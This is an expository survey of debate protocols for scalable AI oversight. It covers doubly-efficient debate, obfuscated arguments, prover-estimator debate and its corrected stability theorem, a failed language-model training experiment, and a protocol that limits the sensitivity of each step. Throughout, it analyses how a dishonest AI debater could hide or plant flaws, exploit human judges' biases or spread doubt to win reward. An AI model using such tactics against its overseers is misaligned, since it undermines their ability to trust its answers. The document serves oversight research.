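Memory contents can be too long to compare directly, but the verifier can compare short fingerprints instead. *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (2022), a paper on blockchains, uses a similar search on long lists of records. Each party sends a fingerprint of its whole list, computed from the fingerprints of the list's two halves. Each half's fingerprint is computed the same way. If the parties' fingerprints differ, the verifier asks for those of the halves, picks the first half where they differ, and repeats this until it reaches a single record.

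This is established technology. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum report that one of their protocols is practical with real cloud servers. *Refereed Learning* (2025) describes refereed protocols as simpler and much more efficient than those that check a single untrusted party. It also reports that one of the 2013 protocols is in commercial use among competing parties and gives them a reason to be truthful. However, it notes that the known protocols don't seem to apply directly to its own problem, verifying properties of black boxes such as trained models.

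The method has two requirements that AI oversight often can't meet. Both parties must be able to carry out the entire computation, and two honest runs must agree at every step. Irving and colleagues note that their debate protocol for simulations works only when the simulation is deterministic. If step 700 is a judgment about whether a human would consider a study well designed, two honest systems may give different answers. In an obfuscated argument, there may be no computation to compare. For example, a debater who claims that RSA-2048 has no factor in some range hasn't searched the range, and the opponent can't search it either.

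In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted halving to debates that include questions for a human. Alice states what the memory should contain at the midpoint, and Bob reruns the computation and says which half is wrong. They repeat this on the wrong half until one step remains, which the judge checks with at most one question to a human. For a computation that takes T steps and uses S memory, the debaters' work grows in proportion to T log T and the judge's in proportion to S log T. The judge has to look through about log T complete memory states, which is easy if the memory holds a running count of records but slow if it holds a draft contract.

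### Writing the whole argument out

The main protocol in the same paper, doubly-efficient debate, avoids this reading. As in the database example, Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one, and the judge checks it by reading only that step and the earlier entries it depends on.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for any question that a program can settle in T steps, where some of the steps may ask for a human judgement. The honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and does work proportional to T log T, only slightly more than it takes to answer the question. The judge asks the human at most one question, however large T is, and does work proportional to l log T, where l is the length of a question to the human.

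If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one entry in her record doesn't follow from the entries it relies on. Bob runs the program himself, finds that entry and points the judge to it. The judge therefore always sees a failing step when the answer is wrong, which is a full location guarantee. If Alice's answer is right and her record is honest, every entry passes, wherever Bob points.

Alice can't hide an error in this record because Bob can recompute every entry. Each entry is either a mechanical step or a question to a human, and by assumption Bob can predict the human's answer. In an obfuscated argument, by contrast, a single line may state the result of a search that neither side could carry out.

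*The judge can decide a debate by reading very little of it.* In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Take a computation made of a million simple logical operations arranged in a thousand layers. If the debaters work their way down layer by layer, the judge reads about 1,001 bits. If Alice writes out the result of every operation and Bob points to a faulty one, the judge reads only 23 bits: 20 for the location, one for Alice's result there, and two for the inputs. But Alice then has to write a million bits, compared with about a thousand in total for the layer-by-layer debate.

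The 2026 paper also proves that, for every problem a polynomial-length debate can settle, there is a debate in which the judge reads only a number of bits that grows logarithmically with the input's length. How much the judge can read therefore need not limit what debate can settle. But the proof again assumes all-powerful debaters, so it leaves open whether a realistic opponent could find the error.

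#### Human answers that vary

People don't always give the same answer to a question, so the 2023 paper includes a version in which Alice states the probability that a human would say yes. Its example is a review of research on whether caffeine improves students' learning. Alice excludes a study and estimates a 75% chance that a human would see a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

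If Bob doesn't object, the debaters need a random yes or no with the stated probability, and neither should be able to rig it. Each names a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole-number part. The answer at that step is yes if the result is below the stated probability. For instance, if that probability is 0.75, then 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3, so the answer is yes.

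Small errors in these probabilities can accumulate. If Alice shifts each of T probabilities by about 1/T, she may reverse the outcome even though no single step looks wrong. The theorem therefore requires that changing the probabilities of the human's answers by a small amount changes the probability of the final verdict by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements then grows with K<sup>2</sup> instead of T. The honest debater wins with a probability of at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can raise this probability.

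For some computations K is as large as T, and the protocol then saves nothing. Even with K = 1, the protocol needs about 20 million human judgements of the one disputed step under the constants in the written proof. A machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and the theorem describes how the required work grows, so this figure is a poor guide to what a practical version would need.

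#### The price in length

The main drawback of doubly-efficient debate is the length of the argument. Li and colleagues point out that on a tree with q subclaims per split and d levels, it reduces the number of human questions to one but still takes time proportional to q<sup>d</sup>, which they consider infeasible in most cases. With ten subclaims per split and twelve levels, Alice would have to write a trillion steps and Bob would have to check them.

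For the large software change discussed earlier, this would require the AI system that wrote the code to document how and why every piece of it works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025). In a recursive debate, the system would explain only the parts that the reviewer questions.

Some conclusions may also have no complete argument short enough for a human to check, however much an AI system knows about the subject. The 2023 paper leaves this case open, along with what happens when the debaters predict human judgements imperfectly or when the human is wrong about some questions. The last two matter for the location guarantee, since Bob may point to a step that the human accepts if he mispredicts the human's judgement.

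The guarantee also depends on Bob after training. In the 2023 proposal, no human takes part once the system is in use, and people trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. His silence is good evidence that the output has no flaw only if he could have checked every step.

### Testing the proposer on a related problem

In 2024 Brown-Cohen and Irving looked for a way to make the arguments short again. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* separates the steps that a human can judge from those that an AI system can settle with shortcuts learned in training. Suppose an argument takes 1,000 of the AI's steps, each of which expands into 1,000 steps that a human could judge. Writing out the full expansion takes a million steps. In a recursive version, Alice writes her 1,000 steps, Bob picks one, Alice expands only that one, and Bob picks again, so Alice writes 2,000 steps in total.

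This fails if Alice's 1,000 steps include answers that neither debater can get from a shortcut. Alice can still state them confidently, and if one is false, Bob doesn't know which. He has to expand all 1,000 steps to find it, which takes the million steps that recursion was supposed to save.

Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed letting Bob test whether Alice can answer questions of this kind. He makes up a similar question whose answer he already knows and puts it to a fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the argument depends on finding factors, for example, he can multiply two primes of his own and ask whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy answers incorrectly, Bob may continue the debate on his own question, which he can win because he knows the factors. If the copy answers correctly, Bob must return to Alice's original argument and pick a step from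 it.

The test would address a problem that Barnes and Christiano had left open, which is that a judge can't tell whether the opponent's failure to find an error is evidence that the argument is sound. If Alice can reliably answer such questions, an equally capable Bob should be able to as well, so his failure to find a false step would be evidence that there is none. If she can't, she had no basis for the answers in her argument.

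But the overseer would learn less than in the other protocols, and the result is closer to non-acceptance than to location. When Bob wins on his own question, the step that the overseer sees fail isn't part of Alice's original argument. The overseer learns that Alice claimed knowledge she doesn't have, but not which of the 1,000 steps is false, or even whether any of them is, since Alice may have guessed them all correctly.

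The proposal also works only if Bob can create questions with known answers and Alice can't tell them from real ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving found cases where he can't create them. One uses a cryptographic hash function, for which nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen output. If every question asks for an input that produces the same fixed output, Bob can't prepare an example without solving the hard problem himself. He can prepare one for a slightly different problem, in which each question comes with its own output, by choosing an input first, computing its output and putting that output in the question.

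They also considered requiring that each type of problem be as likely to come up as its opposite. Bob could then take any question and candidate answer and, if the answer turned out to be wrong, ask the opposite question, for which it would be right. However, a question can be much harder than its opposite. It is easy to find out whether a path of at most a given length connects two points in a network, but famously hard to find out whether a longer path connects them without visiting any point twice. Under this requirement, the debaters would therefore have to solve problems that are beyond them.

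In the comments, a reader asked whether Alice could reply "I don't know" to Bob's question. A fresh copy of Alice would notice that it doesn't know the factors of Bob's number, while Alice might still claim to know the factors of the number in the main debate. The researchers agreed that this was a problem. A judge could hold repeated answers of "I don't know" against Alice only if there were some reason to believe that Bob's questions are about as hard as the ones in her argument. The researchers didn't know how to state that assumption in a useful form, so they couldn't make the protocol work.

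Milder cases may be easier to solve. If the task is to find the best option of some kind, Alice may offer the best she has found so far while knowing that more work would turn up a better one. Another reply under the post suggested giving one debater more computing time, then the other, and seeing whether the verdict changes. This doesn't work for factoring, because there is no useful partial result between finding no factor and finding one. The researchers added that they already knew of a different protocol with better properties but had not yet published it.

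## Prover-estimator debate: denying reward to a flawed argument without finding the flaw

The protocols that show the overseer a failing step all need an opponent who can find it. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol that doesn't. Alice, now called the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely the subclaims are to be true instead of picking one to attack, and Alice earns points by showing that his estimates are wrong. If her argument is flawed and neither of them knows where, she can't show that his estimates are wrong, so the argument earns her almost nothing.

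The main theorem in the first version of the accompanying paper contained an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected it in a version dated 23 July 2026, which also changed the size of the rewards.

### The rules and the rewards

A debate in the corrected version runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question yes or no. Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
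3. Bob gives a joint distribution, meaning a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. With ten subclaims there are 1,024 combinations.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities. The rule that all parties agreed on at the start turns it into a verdict on the current claim.
5. Alice picks one subclaim and the debate returns to step 2. Bob must stand by the probability that his joint distribution gives to that subclaim.
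6. After d splits, a human judges the one claim that remains.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Before the human's judgment, the scoring mostly compares the probability Bob gave a claim with the probability implied by his distribution over its subclaims. Suppose he gave the claim 70%, Alice said this was too low, and his distribution implies 90%. Alice then earns 0.2 points on average, multiplied by a weight for that round. If she had said "too high", she would have lost the same amount. In the last round, the human's verdict replaces the implied probability.

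The weights grow by a factor of ρ, the stability number, from one round to the next. With ρ = 4 and three splits, they are:

| Stage | What earns Alice points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | A yes or no drawn with Bob's opening probability matches her answer | 1/256 |
| First split | Bob's new estimates contradict his old one in the direction she named | 1/64 |
| Second split | The same | 1/16 |
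| Third split | The same | 1/4 |
| Human judgment | The human's verdict differs from Bob's last estimate in the direction she named | 1 |

The increase in weight stops Bob from escaping an honest Alice by admitting the truth gradually. Suppose her claim is true and Bob gives it 0%, which avoids losing the opening 1/256. If he is honest about the subclaims, his estimates now imply 100%, and he loses 1/64. To stay consistent with 0%, he must be wrong by at least a quarter about some subclaim, because the stability is 4, and Alice picks that subclaim. If he is honest at the second split, he loses 1/16 of that quarter, which is again 1/64. If he keeps lying, his error can shrink to a sixteenth and then to a sixty-fourth, but the weight quadruples each time. He loses at least 1/64 whenever he stops lying, and the human makes him stop at the last round.

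Alice has to be consistent too. If the human needs to see part of her evidence in the last round, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies it, so she can't adapt the evidence to how the debate went. Cross-examination served the same purpose in the earlier protocols.

### One hidden flaw among ten subclaims

Suppose Alice's claim holds only if all ten of its subclaims do, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Like the honest debater in the physics experiments, Bob knows that the claim is false, so he gives it a probability of 0%. He then gives a 10% probability to each of the ten combinations in which exactly one subclaim is false. In this way he says that there is an error without saying where it is. Every combination that can be drawn makes Alice's claim false, which agrees with Bob's 0%, so she earns nothing from the comparison.

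Each subclaim on its own now has a 90% probability. Alice will usually pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by 0.1. If she splits it into ten more, Bob puts 90% on all ten being true and 1% on each combination with a single false one. Each new subclaim then has a 99% probability, so his estimate for a true one is off by 0.01. After a third split, the probability is 99.9% and the error is 0.001. If Alice says that 99.9% is too low and the human finds the claim true, she earns 0.001 points. In one debate out of a thousand, she picks the false claim and loses 0.999 points, so on average she earns nothing.

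Bob needs the joint distribution for this. If he could state only ten separate probabilities of 90%, and the draw treated them as independent, Alice's claim would be true in about 35% of draws. She could then call his 0% too low and collect the difference as reward, even though he was right.

The opponent, Bob, also has an easier job than in ordinary recursive debate, where he would have to pick the false subclaim out of ten at each of the three levels. Here he only has to be uncertain in a reasonable way. Alice must identify a specific estimate that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

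### Stability and the error in the first version

A dishonest Bob can also spread doubt over a sound argument. To protect honest provers, the protocol uses stability to limit how far many small doubts together can shift the verdict on the main claim. The split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the verdict is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. The number ρ equals the fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from query complexity.

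If a main claim needs all ten of its true subclaims, ρ is 10, because Bob can give each subclaim a 5% chance of being false, with no two false at once, and so give the main claim a 50% chance of being false. If the main claim needs only any six of the ten, ρ is 2, because at least five subclaims must be false together for the main claim to be false, and the same 5% chances allow this with a probability of at most 10%.

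The first version mishandled linked errors because it measured Bob's errors by conditional probabilities, the probability he gives each subclaim once he knows whether the earlier ones are true. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, the probability he gives each subclaim on its own. The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but Bob sees a 5% chance that they all fail together and a 95% chance that they are all true. Each marginal probability is off by only 5 percentage points. But if the first subclaim fails, he considers the second certain to fail, so that conditional probability is off by 100 points.

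The old definition covered only distributions in which every conditional probability was nearly right, so it left this one out. If ten subclaims each had a 5% chance of failing, a claim that needed six of them to hold would fail about once in 16,000 times if they failed independently, but once in 20 if they all failed together. A split could satisfy the old definition and still be vulnerable to a Bob who links his doubts. The mistake was in the theorem's guarantee for honest provers. Chen, Li and Xun, who found it, are now the last three authors of the paper.

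The correction weakens the stability guarantee. In a comment on the forum post, Beth Barnes noted that the original definition required the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. Under the corrected definition, this is impossible when a claim depends on its subclaims, because if they all fail together 5% of the time, the claim fails at least 5% of the time too. So ρ is never below 1, and stability now limits how fast errors grow up the tree. Brown-Cohen and Irving had described a stable argument as one where, for example, 90% confidence in each subclaim justifies 95% confidence in the main claim. With ρ = 4, the corrected definition guarantees only 60%.

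They sought stability through independent evidence, since many separate reasons rarely all fail at once. They also asked whether a human judge, shown three pieces of evidence, could tell if the three were independent. The corrected definition doesn't depend on the answer, because it covers every way Bob might link the errors. Redundancy still helps, and in software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice should supply enough tests to make her code credible even if Bob doubts that any single test proves much. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe the opposite case, a change that puts all of a task's logic into one giant Python function. Such a function is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where they are.

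### What the theorem promises each side

Under the completeness half of the theorem, an honest Alice expects to earn at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> points against any Bob, even one with unlimited computing power. This assumes that she can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up in her tree and that every split is ρ-stable. Her strategy is to always tell the truth about the direction of Bob's error and continue with the subclaim he has most wrong.

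The first of these conditions rules out arguments that are stable but rest on claims nobody can answer. Geoffrey Irving explained in the comments that one can make an argument stable by rewriting the problem mathematically so that every claim has plenty of independent evidence. But the rewritten claims may be ones that nobody can answer. Alice needs only one argument that is both stable and within her knowledge.

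Soundness holds without either condition. For every strategy of Alice's, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average score at or below p/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η, where p is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a small margin. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an Alice who is always right can earn at least 1/256, or about 0.004 points, while one who is always wrong earns at most η. An Alice who is right on 90% of questions can earn at most about 0.0035 plus η.

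These differences are small compared with the whole point a player can win in the last round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare them with blind guessing, which catches a flaw about once in 1,000 debates when there are three levels of ten-way splits. They estimate that their protocol gives a useful training signal after a number of debates proportional to ρ<sup>d</sup>, which is 64 here.

Bob can make η as small as he likes by using more computation. The proof gives him a circuit whose size grows in proportion to q2<sup>3q</sup>nd²/η², where n is the length of the question. Each element of the circuit may consult Alice's strategy. The margin has to be well below 1/256 to be useful, and one more level with ρ = 4 multiplies the factor 1/η² by 16. Increasing the number of subclaims has an even larger effect. Going from four to ten multiplies the bound by about 650,000, because Bob has to deal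 with every combination of answers.

The paper describes Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but this is only reasonable when q, the number of subclaims, is small and fixed. The easiest way to make an argument stable is to support each claim with a lot of evidence, which makes q large. At 99 subclaims, the factor 2<sup>3q</sup> alone is about 10<sup>89</sup>. The formula is an upper bound from a proof, and a trained model might need far less effort, but the theorem gives little assurance when a claim is split into many subclaims.

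#### Why Alice has to commit first

The soundness result lets Bob choose his strategy after Alice has chosen hers. The outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower gives the best reply. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, so her strategy must be fixed first. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several updates to Bob for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her.

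If nearly all questions have a stable argument that Alice can give, she provably answers a fraction of less than 5ε of the questions wrongly at such an equilibrium. The same ε sets how close training must come to the equilibrium. To keep wrong answers below 5% with ρ = 4 and d = 3, each side must be within 1/25,600 of a point of the best it could do. Li and colleagues consider this kind of equilibrium harder to train for and much weaker than one where honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

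The soundness guarantee also holds only on average over the questions used in training. Alice might be rewarded every time she gives a wrong answer to a particular question, if such questions are rare enough. This may be acceptable for a training signal, which only has to push the model in the right direction overall. It offers little to an overseer deciding whether to act on one important answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. By October, Li and colleagues had a different protocol with a worst-case guarantee for the same class of problems.

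### Estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth

In the example with one hidden flaw, it was easy to see what Bob should say. For arbitrary arguments, the proof uses a property called indistinguishability. Suppose Alice sees Bob's probabilities for a set of subclaims and a list marking each subclaim true or false. The list is either the real answers or a random draw from Bob's distribution. If she can't tell which, she can't reliably say whether Bob's probabilities are too high or too low, because knowing that would let her tell the two kinds of list apart.

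The formal definition uses a class of tests, each of which gives a score between −1 and 1. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if, for every test, the average score on real answers differs by less than some small δ from the average score on answers drawn from Bob's probabilities. Both averages are taken over questions as well as answers. Bob's individual probabilities can be far from the truth, as long as the tests don't detect the errors. The tests are small programs that can use Alice's own abilities.

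The proof constructs such a Bob by correcting him step by step:

1. Bob starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability.
2. The procedure looks for a test that can distinguish his probabilities from the truth.
3. If it finds one, it shifts his probabilities in the direction that the test reveals, and looks again.

A standard result about this method, online gradient descent, shows that the number of corrections Bob can need is at most proportional to 2<sup>q</sup>/δ². Each correction adds only a modest amount of computation, so the finished Bob is not too large.

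Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run this procedure in practice. Every correction compares Bob's estimates with the true answers, and finding those may take an exponential amount of computation. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training has to find him. The soundness guarantee depends on Bob giving good estimates, so if training produces a worse Bob, a dishonest Alice can exploit his mistakes.

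#### Bob has to know what Alice knows

One reader of the forum post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Suppose she planted it in one of the thousand bottom claims from the earlier example. Bob spreads his doubt evenly, giving each claim a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice leads the debate to the false claim and says that 99.9% is too high. The human agrees with her, and she earns 0.999 points, about 256 times what the protocol guarantees her for an honest and stable argument.

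The overseer would at least have seen a failing step in this debate. But the AI system that built the flawed argument would have received the reward, and training would teach it to do so again. When the incentives are wrong, training on a debate does harm even if the debate shows where the flaw is.

Irving replied that the paper assumes both sides have access to the same heuristics, for instance as copies of one model. If Bob is similar to Alice and can see her reasoning or context, she shouldn't be able to hide things from him. He added that this fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model, and that any such result needs some condition ensuring that Bob knows what Alice knows. In the proof, Bob meets this condition by consulting Alice's strategy. If the argument contains a planted flaw, he can find out which subclaim she would choose and lower his estimate for it in advance.

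Another reader raised the problem of human bias. If people always judge claims with a positive tone to be probable, Alice can write her subclaims in that tone, and Bob loses either by disagreeing with the human or by contradicting himself. Irving answered that the theorem concerns whether debate reproduces the answer of the full process, in which humans judge every claim at the bottom of the tree. Whether that answer is safe is a separate question, and systematic bias can make it unsafe. He was particularly worried about using such methods to supervise automated safety research, since people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

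### When sound and flawed arguments earn the same

Suppose two arguments each rest on a thousand bottom-level claims, all of which must be true. The first has one false claim that nobody can find. The second is sound, but Bob treats it as flawed. In both cases he gives the main claim a probability of 0% and assumes that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. The human then checks one bottom-level claim. In the sound argument it is always true, and Alice earns 0.001 points. In the flawed one it is true 999 times out of 1,000, and she earns the same 0.001.

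An overseer who watches a single debate will therefore almost always see the same thing either way. With the weights for ρ = 4, an honest and stable argument would have earned Alice at least 0.004 points. Bob has cut the reward for the sound but unstable argument to about a quarter of that minimum, and training will encourage him to do this because he gains what Alice loses. This is why the protocol rejects some correct arguments along with the flawed ones.

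Setting the weights for ρ = 10, the true stability of these splits, would make the guarantee cover the sound argument but reduce the reward for honesty to 1/10,000 of a point. A signal that small is little use when the whole argument has only a thousand claims to check. The protocol therefore has no advantage over an exhaustive search for arguments in which every step must hold, such as mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can verify, and saving prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on looser evidence.

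The overseer gets a guarantee of non-acceptance. A low score may mean that the argument is flawed, that it is sound but unstable, or that Alice couldn't answer her own subclaims. Bob may state explicitly in his distribution that one of the ten subclaims is false, but this doesn't count as detecting a flaw, because he has the same incentive to say it about a sound but unstable argument. His statement therefore has no more weight than a debater's bare claim that there is an error somewhere.

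Withholding reward from a flawed argument is still useful in training, even if no one finds the flaw. An AI system that gets no reward for obfuscated arguments has no reason to produce them, and one that could make either a stable or an unstable argument for a true answer has a reason to choose the stable one. The drawback is that true answers with no stable argument also go unrewarded, and the theory doesn't establish how many of these there are.

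### The dispute over what the protocol solves

Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods based on decomposition. She found the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a little misleading and believed it would be changed. The July 2026 version has the same title, although its abstract now describes mitigating the problem.

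Jacob Pfau, who had worked with Irving on the debate safety case, asked her to elaborate and suggested two possible reasons. She might already have understood that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness. He thought most people who knew of the problem hadn't understood this, so the result should be significant news to them. Or she might have thought that proving that a small enough Bob exists was too weak a result to matter in practice.

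Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. Her post with Christiano was about how to distinguish a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest, obfuscated ones. They had never claimed that a judge couldn't achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She thought the new protocol didn't solve the examples in that post.

The two of them agree about the mathematics. Before 2025 it was unclear whether a recursive debate could deny a dishonest prover her reward without giving Bob vastly more computing power, and a proof that it can is real progress on soundness. But Barnes and Christiano posed the problem of telling two arguments apart, and here Barnes is right. In the RSA-2048 debate, Bob can now keep a prover who claims that the number has no factors from earning much, but an honest prover who presents a long proof that the number is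 composite, with every step essential, may earn just as little.

Barnes saw two broad reasons for hope. One is that the problem may be rare in practice. It may be hard to build obfuscated arguments for arbitrary claims, or there may usually be a compact and stable argument for whatever the debaters know. Perhaps the honest debaters in her own experiments should have used more independent lines of evidence. She thought cases without a compact and stable argument were easy to find, though perhaps uncommon. Her example, which she credited to Christiano, was a model that has learned to translate without supervision.

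The other hope is a protocol that can detect when the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there were one. A judge could then trust some long and unstable arguments. In the RSA-2048 example, the judge could trust the primality proof because an error in it would be easier to find than a factor. Prover-estimator debate doesn't use this difference. It tests only how sensitive an argument is to errors, and the primality proof can be as sensitive as the argument for the false claim about factors.

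How often stable arguments exist is an empirical question, and Pfau proposed a way to study it. Two debaters who have read a textbook argue over whether it uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, in front of a judge who hasn't seen the proof. A dishonest debater can present a different but valid proof, so checking the mathematics won't show which proof the textbook uses. The debaters have to argue about which proof would be natural or clear. Pfau acknowledged that it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in this setting.

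Irving thought most scalable oversight experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect obfuscation at all. Barnes wanted studies with well-trained human judges who engage closely with the arguments. She also wanted the studies to test whether judges reach the right answer with very high reliability, a harder standard than beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

### Training language models on the protocol

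In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first attempt to train language models end to end on prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and the estimator were separate copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and later runs used models with 3 and 8 billion. Larger language models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, took the human's place and judged the final claims by majority vote over several checks.

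The estimator trained every round on its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the correct answer. The prover trained by reinforcement learning every fifth round, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This schedule lets the estimator adapt to the prover before the prover changes again, as recommended in the theory.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without a clear upward trend, and its Brier score fluctuated throughout. The prover's average reward was mostly negative for the smallest model and close to zero for the larger ones. Training hardly changed the prover's behaviour, so an untrained prover would probably have done about as well. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the first subclaim didn't represent the main claim and the next had little to do with the first. The estimator answered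 close to 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou call this an incentive–optimization mismatch. The theory describes what happens once both sides have found good strategies, but gradient-based training may never get them there. They match each assumption with what happened to it:

| What the theory assumes | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| The estimator gives well-calibrated probabilities | Its errors varied widely and did not consistently shrink |
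| The prover's splits are stable | Subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support |
| Each side gives close to its best reply | The prover barely changed and earned about zero or less |
| The final judge is reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

They also argue that these failures make one another worse. Badly formed subclaims are hard to judge, so the judge's verdicts become noisy. The estimator then learns from poor labels, and the prover has no consistent mistakes to exploit.

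The diagnosis is plausible because the theorem proves that a good Bob exists without giving a usable way to train him. But the experiment is weak evidence for it. Guan and Hou maintain that the failures are structural and not just a matter of scale, yet they also list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 rounds. The main experiment had at most 100 rounds, with an update every fifth, so the prover received only about 20 updates. The models also couldn't split a reading question into relevant subclaims, so the experiment couldn't test the theory's predictions about what happens when the splits are good.

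The set-up also differed from the protocol. The estimator learned from labels on the subclaims, which an overseer wouldn't have for claims too hard to judge. It could also state its beliefs as independent probabilities for each subclaim, which can't express that exactly one of ten is false. The debates were shallow and had no deliberately hidden flaws, so the study didn't test how the protocol handles obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou propose making the judge's verdicts reliable first, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are well calibrated, and introducing deep trees with hidden errors only once joint training is stable.

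## Debate that limits how much any one step can matter

Prover-estimator debate withholds reward from a flawed argument but doesn't show the overseer a failing step. In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a protocol that does show one, for the same class of stable arguments. If no single subclaim can matter much to the verdict, a wrong conclusion must depend on many false subclaims, and someone who picks subclaims at random will soon pick a false one.

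### What Alice and Bob do

Alice defends a claim and Bob questions it, as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question yes or no.
2. She splits the current claim into q subclaims and says whether each is true. Under the rule that all parties agreed on at the start, these answers must imply her answer to the current claim, or she loses at once.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the verdict is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, ρ, Alice loses at once.
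4. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate returns to step 2.
5. After d splits, a human judges the claim that remains, one of the leaves of the tree. Alice wins if the human agrees with her answer to it.

Here Bob needs only the rule and Alice's list of answers. He doesn't have to work out which answer is false, as he did in the 2018 protocol, or give good probabilities, as he did in prover-estimator debate. The judge also has the rule and the list, so she can repeat his calculation, and a dishonest Bob can't win by falsely calling an argument too sensitive.

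However, the rule must give the correct verdict on a claim whenever the answers to the subclaims are correct, and a human must be able to confirm this easily. For example, the earlier rule accepts a statistical assumption if most published papers in the field are correct and support it. If the assumption can fail even then, no amount of sampling will reveal the problem, because Bob tests only the subclaims.

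### Measuring sensitivity

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with fractional block sensitivity, which equals the stability number ρ in prover-estimator debate. The measure comes from query complexity, the study of how much of an input an algorithm has to read. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support the assumption. If 17 of those turn out to be bad, only 49 are left and she loses her majority. Any 17 of the 66 therefore form a sensitive block, a set of subclaims for which reversing all of Alice's answers reverses the verdict.

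The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that can be assigned to the sensitive blocks, where each weight is zero or more and the weights of the blocks containing any one subclaim add up to at most 1. Each block's weight here counts toward the limit for 17 of the 66 papers, so the total can't exceed 66/17, or about 3.9. Spreading the weight evenly over all such blocks reaches that total. Smaller blocks count toward fewer limits, so they allow more total weight and the sensitivity is higher.

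The dual problem puts the weights on the subclaims instead. Every sensitive block must contain a total weight of at least 1, and the aim is to minimize the weight used overall. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates*, a 2016 paper on query complexity, describes the two problems as packing blocks and hitting them. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 papers is enough, and the total is again 66/17. A standard theorem about linear programs guarantees that the two problems always have the same optimal total.

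Bob divides each dual weight by the total to get his probabilities. Here, he is equally likely to pick any of the 66 papers that Alice says support the assumption. He never picks any of the other 33, because an error about those could only strengthen her majority. If her conclusion is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so his chance of picking one she is wrong about is at least 17/66, or about 26%.

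His chance depends on how large a majority Alice claims:

| Papers that Alice says support the assumption, out of 99 | Bad papers needed to overturn the majority | Sensitivity | Bob's minimum chance of picking a bad paper if the conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

Li and colleagues give ρ = 4 for a two-thirds majority, which is exact when two-thirds of the papers support the claim and the number of papers is very large. With a limit of 4, Alice has to claim at least 66 of the 99. If she claims only 50, a single bad paper would overturn her majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to rule that out. To avoid this, she loses under the protocol even if all 50 papers are good.

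When a claim depends on all n of its steps, each step is a sensitive block by itself and can have a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is n.

The dual weights don't have to be equal. Suppose a claim holds if a dataset is genuine and at least six of ten analyses support it, and Alice says that all eleven subclaims are true. A fake dataset is enough to overturn the verdict, so that subclaim needs a weight of 1. Overturning it through the analyses takes five false subclaims, so each analysis needs a weight of only 1/5, and the total is 3. Bob picks the dataset a third of the time and each analysis one time in fifteen. If the claim is false, he has at least a one in three chance of picking a false subclaim, whichever ones Alice lied about. If he picked uniformly, he would miss a fake dataset ten times out of eleven.

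For a majority vote, symmetry gives the weights immediately. An arbitrary rule with q subclaims may have almost 2<sup>q</sup> sensitive blocks, and each block adds a condition to the dual problem. The method is therefore most practical for simple rules.

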